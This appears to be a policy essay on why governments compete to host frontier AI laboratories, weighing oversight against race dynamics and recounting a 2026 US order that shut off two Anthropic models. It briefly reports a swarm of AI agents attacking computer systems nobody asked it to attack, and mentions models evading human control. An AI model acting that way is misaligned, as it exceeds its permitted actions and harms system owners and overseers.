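# Keeping Frontier AI Laboratories at Home: National Leadership, Oversight and the Race to Host

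## What it means to keep a frontier laboratory at home, and why governments want to

A frontier artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Few companies have the money, chips and staff for this work, and governments now treat each laboratory's location as a matter of national policy. Governments offer laboratories land, electricity, public data, investment and light regulation. Some also restrict the sale of AI companies to foreign buyers.

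Most of the reasons governments want a frontier laboratory at home would apply to any valuable industry: growth, tax revenue, military strength and influence over technical standards. With AI, they also have reason to want oversight of a potentially dangerous technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI laboratories, warned that the most capable models could come to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or evade human control. A government that takes the warning seriously wants to know what a laboratory is building and to be able to stop it. Both seem easier if the laboratory is subject to that government's courts and regulators.

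### The parts of a laboratory

Keeping a laboratory "at home" can mean several things, because its parts can be in different countries. Like any company, it has a place of incorporation, a headquarters, owners, staff and customers. It also has model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and needs compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models). Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Each part gives the state where it is located a different kind of leverage over the company.

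| Part | What the state where it lies can do, if its law provides |
| --- | --- |
| Place of incorporation | Set the rules for directors and shareholders, and settle disputes over control of the company |
| Headquarters | Serve orders on the managers, demand documents, impose fines, screen or forbid a foreign takeover |
| Owners | Give orders to the parent company, which controls its subsidiaries abroad |
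| Staff | Question them under oath, protect those who report wrongdoing, grant or refuse visas |
| Model weights | Require a licence before copies go abroad; order the company to secure or delete copies |
| Compute | Inspect a data centre, or order its operator to halt a training run |
| Customers | Set conditions on the models that companies offer to people in its territory |

If a parliament has not passed a law on inspecting data centres, officials have little to enforce against a data centre in their country beyond ordinary planning, tax and criminal law.

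Anthropic is a good example of this spread. It is a Delaware corporation with its principal offices in San Francisco, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares to the public. It also has a significant London office, as Matt Clifford noted in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Delaware therefore supplies the company law, California and the federal government can regulate the head office, and Britain has influence through the London staff and British customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and put its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

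A laboratory's home state is the state whose law governs its headquarters, its owners and most of its assets. Anthropic's home state, for example, is the United States. A host state has some of the laboratory's offices, staff or data centres, but not its headquarters or owner. Google DeepMind is hard to classify this way because its headquarters are in London and its owner is American.

Clifford's plan divides compute further into sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic compute, which private companies own and run inside Britain; and international compute, which Britain would use under agreements with friendly countries. Clifford expected the sovereign share to be the smallest by far. A government can direct its own machines and regulate private ones on its soil, but for machines abroad it depends on another state's law. Countries that supply chips also have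 some control. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for stricter enforcement of American export controls, which require a licence before listed technology reaches foreign countries or foreign persons. It proposed using location checks on advanced chips to confirm that they had not reached "countries of concern".

### Information, testing and the power to stop

Oversight is a government's ability to learn what a laboratory is doing, test its models and stop it. One way to get this information is to require laboratories to report it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, as *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, describes (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). President Trump rescinded the order in January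 2025.

The usual example of testing is Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute. Its staff examine frontier models before companies release them, and Clifford credited it with being the first such institute to do so. Anderljung and colleagues wanted testers to have experience with the newest models, wide access to the one being tested, and enough money and time. They also wanted the results to reach a regulator or the public, and warned that a shallow test can create false assurance.

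Drug regulation is the simplest example of a power to stop. A manufacturer must show that a drug is sufficiently safe before selling it, and the regulator can refuse approval. Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a similar licence to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them. They also wanted companies to be able to withdraw a model quickly after release. This works only while the company controls the copies, because once the weights have spread, an order to the company can't stop everyone else from running the model.

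Monitoring consists of gathering information and testing models, and a laboratory can agree to both. Britain's institute built up its testing without a law that compels companies to submit models. A government needs legal force to halt a company that wants to go ahead, so a laboratory's location ought to matter most for that power.

### The argument for keeping laboratories

Put step by step, the argument runs as follows.

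1. A country needs frontier laboratories of its own in order to lead in AI.
2. A state can inspect and compel what is on its territory, and has much less hold over a laboratory elsewhere.
3. A laboratory that leaves may go to a state that supervises it less carefully.
4. So a government that keeps its laboratories at home serves both national leadership and safety.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine. The conclusion, on the fourth line, contains a judgement about how much leadership and safety are worth.

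Whether a country needs its own laboratories to lead depends on what it hopes to lead in. Ritchie and colleagues expect the economic gains from AI to come primarily from its use, with users rather than developers capturing most of the value, so a country might prosper by using models built elsewhere. Influence over rules does not strictly require a laboratory either, since they say the European Union can shape markets through its size. The case for a domestic laboratory looks stronger for military strength and for early knowledge of new capabilities, because a foreign government or company can withhold access to its best models.

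To show that hosting a laboratory gives a government power over it, one has to identify particular things that officials learned, tested or forbade and could not have done from abroad. Britain's case suggests that premises and staff are not enough. It has DeepMind's headquarters and large offices of several American laboratories, yet Ritchie and colleagues judge that it lacks the direct influence over the industry that the United States has. Their comparison does not isolate the cause, because the United States has most of the owners but also a much larger market and a strong position in chips.

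The fear that laboratories will leave assumes that they can move, and some parts move far more easily than others. A company can change its place of incorporation on paper. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* lists Tesla and SpaceX among the companies that left Delaware for Texas after a simple majority of shareholders became enough to approve a departure. Headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in large markets tie a company to a location more firmly, and compute contracts on Anthropic's scale presumably do too. Model weights are files, and a company with data centres in two countries can copy them from one to the other. The magazine also predicts that companies will become more mobile as AI agents do more of their work, because that labour can shift between data centres. Cheap electricity, plentiful compute and permissive rules would then decide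 where companies operate. The forecast describes a general trend, and the essay gives no measurements for AI laboratories.

Even a confirmed move would answer only part of the question, since a laboratory might leave a lax state for a stricter one. The prospect of a move can also affect policy even if no laboratory leaves. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It had not legislated when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They suggest that one possible reason was fear of losing investment from companies that could easily go elsewhere.

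Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the government will use its powers, because a state that could inspect a laboratory but never does is no safer for hosting it. The second is that the government gives up less to keep the laboratory than it gains from hosting it. A government that keeps a company by promising not to regulate it, for example, loses much of the control it hoped to gain.

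### Where the argument came from

The concern with leadership is the older one. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would push governments to compete to support national champions, attract researchers and block foreign takeovers. He expected AI to upset the international order in three ways: it would create vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, it might give military supremacy to whichever country invested earliest, and it would eventually speed up science. The essay lists nine things a state can do to advance its interests, roughly from the most common to the least, starting with research funding, moving through blocks on foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships, and ending with nationalisation. Hogarth expected governments to use the more drastic measures much more often, and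 France had already announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval.

That essay hardly treats safety as a reason to keep laboratories at home. If anything, Hogarth saw a conflict between the two, since competition between countries would speed up AI development, and he called nationalism "a dangerous path". He hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good. Until then, he thought smaller countries such as Britain should protect their own companies so that they would be taken seriously when governments negotiated. Clifford recommended the essay as a "must read" in the newsletter *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, six years before he wrote Britain's action plan. In 2023 Hogarth took charge of the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

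Anderljung and colleagues raised the worry about less careful destinations in the 2023 white paper, as a doubt about their own proposals for safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement. They listed regulatory flight among the open questions, writing that regulation "could prove counterproductive" if it led companies to shift their activities to places with lighter rules. They named no laboratory that had moved.

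The paper suggests attaching the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer works. Few people will emigrate to use a different chatbot, and companies want the customers. The paper cites the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which companies voluntarily follow Californian and EU rules elsewhere too. If the remedy worked completely, a laboratory's location would matter little for safety.

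The remedy has limits, though. A rule about which models people may use applies when a company offers them one. It does not easily cover a model that is still in training, or one that the company uses only internally. To regulate those, a government needs legal authority over the laboratory or its data centres. The remedy also favours large markets. Ritchie, Anderljung and colleagues warn that a company facing unfamiliar British requirements might stop serving Britain. Britain would then lose the product without making it any safer.

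### The American and British plans

By 2025 official policy included both halves of the argument, though not equally. The White House opened its July 2025 plan by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". An ecosystem includes more than laboratories, and the plan also covers data centres, chips, exports and the use of AI in ordinary businesses. The White House told federal agencies to identify and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider limiting funds for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective.

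The plan's safety argument is that because American models are the most capable, the risks in them are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Officials who examine American models therefore get an early warning. The plan assigned this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, which was to work "in partnership with" the developers. The early warning is a real benefit of having laboratories nearby, but it depends on the developers' cooperation and on how long rivals take to match American models.

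The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June 2026, shows the same combination. In it, President Trump attributed American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The scheme therefore lets the government get information and test models only with the developer's consent, and any power to stop a release has to come from other law.

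Britain started from a weaker position, with no independent national champion to defend. Clifford argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and that being "the natural home" of advanced AI could decide whether it shapes the technology or watches others make the decisions abroad. The plan is unusually open about what each side would gain. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer frontier companies investment, sites for data centres, access to valuable public data, help bringing in staff from overseas and close work with the national security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the economic gains and influence over how companies govern frontier AI. The government accepted nearly all of the plan's 50 recommendations and announced, in a ministerial statement, a team to support "national champions at the frontier of AI".

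The plan is much less definite about what influence Britain would gain than about what Britain would pay for it. Clifford asked the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, but also to protect the trust the AI Safety Institute had built with the companies and to preserve the country's "pro-innovation" approach. The plan sets out no power to inspect a laboratory or halt a release.

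Critics object that governments competing for the same few laboratories will each weaken their rules to attract them, and that the effort to stay ahead leaves less time to make models safe. They argue that keeping a laboratory at home can reduce safety more than the added oversight improves it. Which side is right in a given country depends on what the government could see, test or stop because the laboratory was there, and on what it gave up to win or keep the laboratory.

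## The objection that competing for laboratories feeds a race

The critics' objection covers two races. In the regulatory race, governments loosen their rules to attract or keep laboratories. In the development race, companies or countries cut back on safety to build a powerful system first. Each race can make the other worse. For example, a government that fears losing the development race has another reason to relax its rules. But a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. A law that stopped laboratories from moving abroad would end the bidding between governments, but two laboratories in the same city could still race each other.

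### How much regulation a laboratory will bear before it leaves

Whether governments have to undercut one another depends on how much it costs a laboratory to move. Suppose the rules at home cost a laboratory r over five years, including fees, delays and lost sales. The rules in another country would cost it r′ over the same period, and moving there would cost m. The laboratory gains from moving only if r − r′ exceeds m. The home government can therefore impose rules that cost up to r′ + m without losing the laboratory.

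An invented example shows how much depends on m. The foreign rules cost $20 million, and the home government wants rules that cost $100 million.

| Cost of moving (m) | Most the home rules can cost (r′ + m) | What happens to the government's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | It must give up three quarters of the plan or lose the laboratory |
| 60 | 80 | It must give up a fifth |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | It can go ahead in full |

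When the moving cost m is 5, the foreign government can push the home government to weaken its rules further. If the foreign government abolishes its own rules, the most that the home rules can cost drops from 25 to 5. When m is 1,000, this has no effect on the plan. Subsidies have the same effect as lighter rules. If a laboratory's moving cost is 60, a foreign offer of 50 lowers the limit on what home rules can cost from 80 to 30.

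A real laboratory has no single m, because some of its parts are much harder to move than others. Relocating an unbuilt data centre, or a start-up that has not chosen its first office, costs almost nothing. Governments might therefore compete fiercely for the next data centre while the headquarters stay where they are.

Officials also have to guess m. A laboratory that would lose 60 by moving has an interest in making them believe it would lose only 5. If they believe this, a bluff about leaving can lead them to settle for rules that cost the laboratory 25 when they could have imposed rules that cost it 80.

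*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a similar choice as a game in three steps. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still selling to customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

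Google Books is one of their examples of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. This let it avoid liability under EU copyright law even though Europeans used the service. Their example of a law that reaches abroad is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, and it requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Such a law in effect raises r′, because a laboratory gains little by moving if it must still follow its old government's rules.

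Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond like this. A company with large physical assets, which a state can seize, has more to lose from evasion than one that delivers a service over the internet. A frontier laboratory has both data centres and files, so it does not fit neatly into either group.

The strategic situation changes when companies can influence foreign governments by sharing the gains from relocating. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and gained well-paid jobs and exports, which gave it more reason to cater to the industry. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. This was a real regulatory race, though it was over tax and technology regulation in general, not AI safety.

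Lancieri and colleagues expect a patchwork of national AI rules with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments consider leadership in AI too important to let another country write the rules. They warn that companies may still play governments off against each other. They cite a 2024 California bill on AI models, which they say the governor vetoed after technology companies invoked the innovation race.

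### Why competing teams cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

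Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake much more capable rivals by dropping its precautions.

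The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the extra risk of disaster in those cases loses it ε/n. Teams stop lowering s when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium because no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

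Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
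| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how teams' knowledge of capabilities affected safety. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of full precautions and causes a disaster with 70% probability.

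Persuading a laboratory to emigrate leaves the number of teams, n, unchanged, while founding a national champion adds one. Official talk of "global dominance" probably raises the enmity between teams, e. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend mergers, joint projects and shared aims. Their result on knowledge also applies to oversight, because a government that publishes its tests of a model tells rivals how close they are. It can avoid this by keeping the results confidential, but then the public has to trust the officials.

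The same set-up also works for a rule that binds only one team, a case the paper does not treat. Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any capability. Without regulation, each chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a law holds one team to full precautions and the other team knows it, the unregulated team's best choice rises to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut precautions so deeply to compete. The risk falls to about 12%. The regulated team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, but its expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its wins no longer end in disaster. In this example, a country makes the race safer by regulating its own laboratory, even if no other country does the same.

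The model leaves out several possibilities that Armstrong and colleagues mention, including that teams could have different enmities, uncertain information or a chance to respond to one another over time. It also assumes a single race with one winner, so nobody learns from a smaller accident. Capability in the model comes from luck rather than investment, and precautions never help a company sell its product. The percentages depend on values of µ and e that nobody has measured, so the model is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

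### Abiri's case against giving up regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how politicians and companies use the race as a reason not to regulate. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a country should put off regulating AI until it has an unbeatable lead, because speed protects it better than oversight does. OpenAI, for instance, told the American government in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas if the country did not meet their energy needs. Abiri sees a narrower version of this reasoning in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing but kept security assessments and content controls.

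According to Abiri, the reasoning depends on three assumptions: that the lead will last, that regulation slows companies enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more security than hasty development takes away.

The evidence against a lasting lead is the strongest part of the objection. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU result may exaggerate the change, because two models that both score near the top of a test cannot be far apart. Still, the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence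 to falling costs, published models and the movement of researchers between employers and countries.

The evidence that regulation slows companies only a little is weaker, because most of it comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorisation by 40%. However, the companies had applied to take part, so they may have been better prepared than most. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a regulator with money and deadlines works faster, but ten months is still a long time in AI. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, which shows that China has real rules but also that rules can cause long delays. Abiri accepts that badly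 designed regulation does harm, but argues that how a country regulates matters far more than whether it regulates at all.

On security, Abiri argues that a rival soon acquires the same capabilities, so a country accepts lasting risks in return for a brief advantage. Abiri concedes that this might be rational if one year of superiority were decisive, for example by letting the country secure its critical infrastructure. Much of the disagreement is over whether it would be. A supporter of speed can add that a short lead is easy to lose, and that even modest regulation might put the rival in front. But if followers catch up within months, the United States presumably could too, so falling behind would be less disastrous.

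### The reply that a lead buys time

Other supporters of American leadership want to use the lead to gain time for caution. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that China would overtake the United States if the Americans simply slowed down. He proposed widening the gap with export controls, so that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* offers some support for this, because in its model a leader with a larger margin takes more precautions when capabilities are public.

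However, if Anthropic waits six months and OpenAI does not, the United States stays ahead of China but Anthropic loses its position. American laboratories can use the national lead to slow down only if they all do so. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the fear of antitrust action may deter them from cooperating, and an agreement to pause development looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Legislation would solve the problem, and it is easier to pass and enforce when the main competitors are in one country, which is one of the better arguments for keeping laboratories at home.

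Some regulation would preserve the American lead. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, pointed out that the United States could have companies report incidents, and clarify their liability for harm, without slowing them. Restrictions on publishing research and model weights would slow foreign rivals more than American companies. Strong limits on large training runs would use up some of the lead, leaving less for later, when the systems may be more dangerous. Stein-Perlman guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading laboratories much, but would have changed that view if foreign laboratories had turned out to be further behind. The post left open whether a laboratory could move abroad to escape American rules.

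### How long the American lead is

By late 2026 the measured lead was a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies offer to the public without releasing the weights. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

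The gap grows daily until a new open-weight model comes out. When Kimi's developers released the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

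These figures are an imperfect measure of the distance between the two countries. They leave out Chinese models whose weights are not public and models that American laboratories have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

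A lag in scores also doesn't measure how much work each country can do with its models. Anthropic argued in a policy paper on American leadership that democracies have a substantial lead in compute. According to the news site The Decoder, the paper includes an estimate that Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, would have 4% of the American company Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A country with far more chips can run more copies of an equally capable model, for research or for cyber operations. The American lead might therefore matter more than a three-month lag suggests, though it might matter less if Chinese companies are quicker to put their models to use.

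### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 would have deliberately given up some of this lead. They mainly responded to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same work faster. In June, Anthropic called on laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

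Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

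In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Under the speed limit, a laboratory would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily promised to wait 14 days, and to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

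A loss of 90 days would use up almost all of the 93-day lead in Raschka's figures and more than all of the 64-day one. But a laboratory that waits keeps working with its older models, so the time it loses depends on how much the new one would have helped. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, the laboratory would take 90 days to do what it could have done in 45, and so would lose 45 days. Two such waits in a year would lose it 90. On these assumptions the United States would still lead after one wait, but a second would bring it level with China unless something else widened the gap. Chinese progress might slow as well, to the extent that it draws on American research and published models. Amodei's plan would keep export controls in place during any talks with China to help protect the lead.

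Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wanted development to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to the September essay, arguing that the leading company should not set the pace for everyone. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that a leading company is asking for rules that would protect it from competitors.

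Some parts of the plan fit that description better than others. Risk assessments and audits are probably a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic, because much of the cost is the same for both. The waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models and would give their rivals time to catch up. A self-interested proposal may still be a good one, but a government that takes the charge seriously has reason to set the length of the waiting period itself.

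It would also have to enforce the wait inside the laboratory, where a rule about sales to customers does not apply. The United States could impose this wait on Anthropic and OpenAI because it is their home state, if Congress passed the law and if complying cost the companies less than leaving. An international agreement, which Britain hopes to begin with its proposed Manchester Compact, would make leaving less attractive by raising r′ where they might move.

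## United States: the order that shut off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release. It needed no new law on AI to do so. The case is direct evidence of what a home state can do to a laboratory. But the government and Anthropic were already in court over military contracts, which affects how far we can trust the government's stated reasons.

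### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history that both sides accept. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon did not object to them at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

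That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon that existing law does not address the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

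On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and, by early March, had designated it a risk under two laws.

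Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the bans on agencies and contractors. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first. The government had originally claimed that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude on military systems, but it later dropped this claim and argued only that it could not trust the company.

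On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered necessary. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The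 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument on the underlying question. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. The government is also accountable to voters, who cannot remove a company's managers. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, as Hegseth told Anthropic. Instead, it used the state's power over a domestic company to try to remove two of Anthropic's safeguards. The case for keeping laboratories at home depends on the government using its influence to make AI safer, and here it used that influence to try to loosen restrictions.

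### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order that called for a voluntary testing scheme and disclaimed any mandatory licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted that the same part of the order would give the government much of what a licensing system needs, including a benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system by order without an existing or new statute to authorise it.

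Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that block dangerous requests. In the weeks before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get round the filters.

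Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

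The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company had offered one of the withdrawn models to hundreds of millions of people.

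An order to one company was enough to shut off both models because Anthropic had not published their weights. The order was narrower than its effect on customers suggests. It restricted who could access the two models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or its American employees from using these two internally.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so emailing a blueprint can be an export.

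The bureau usually controls an item by publishing a rule or adding the item to a list. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national.

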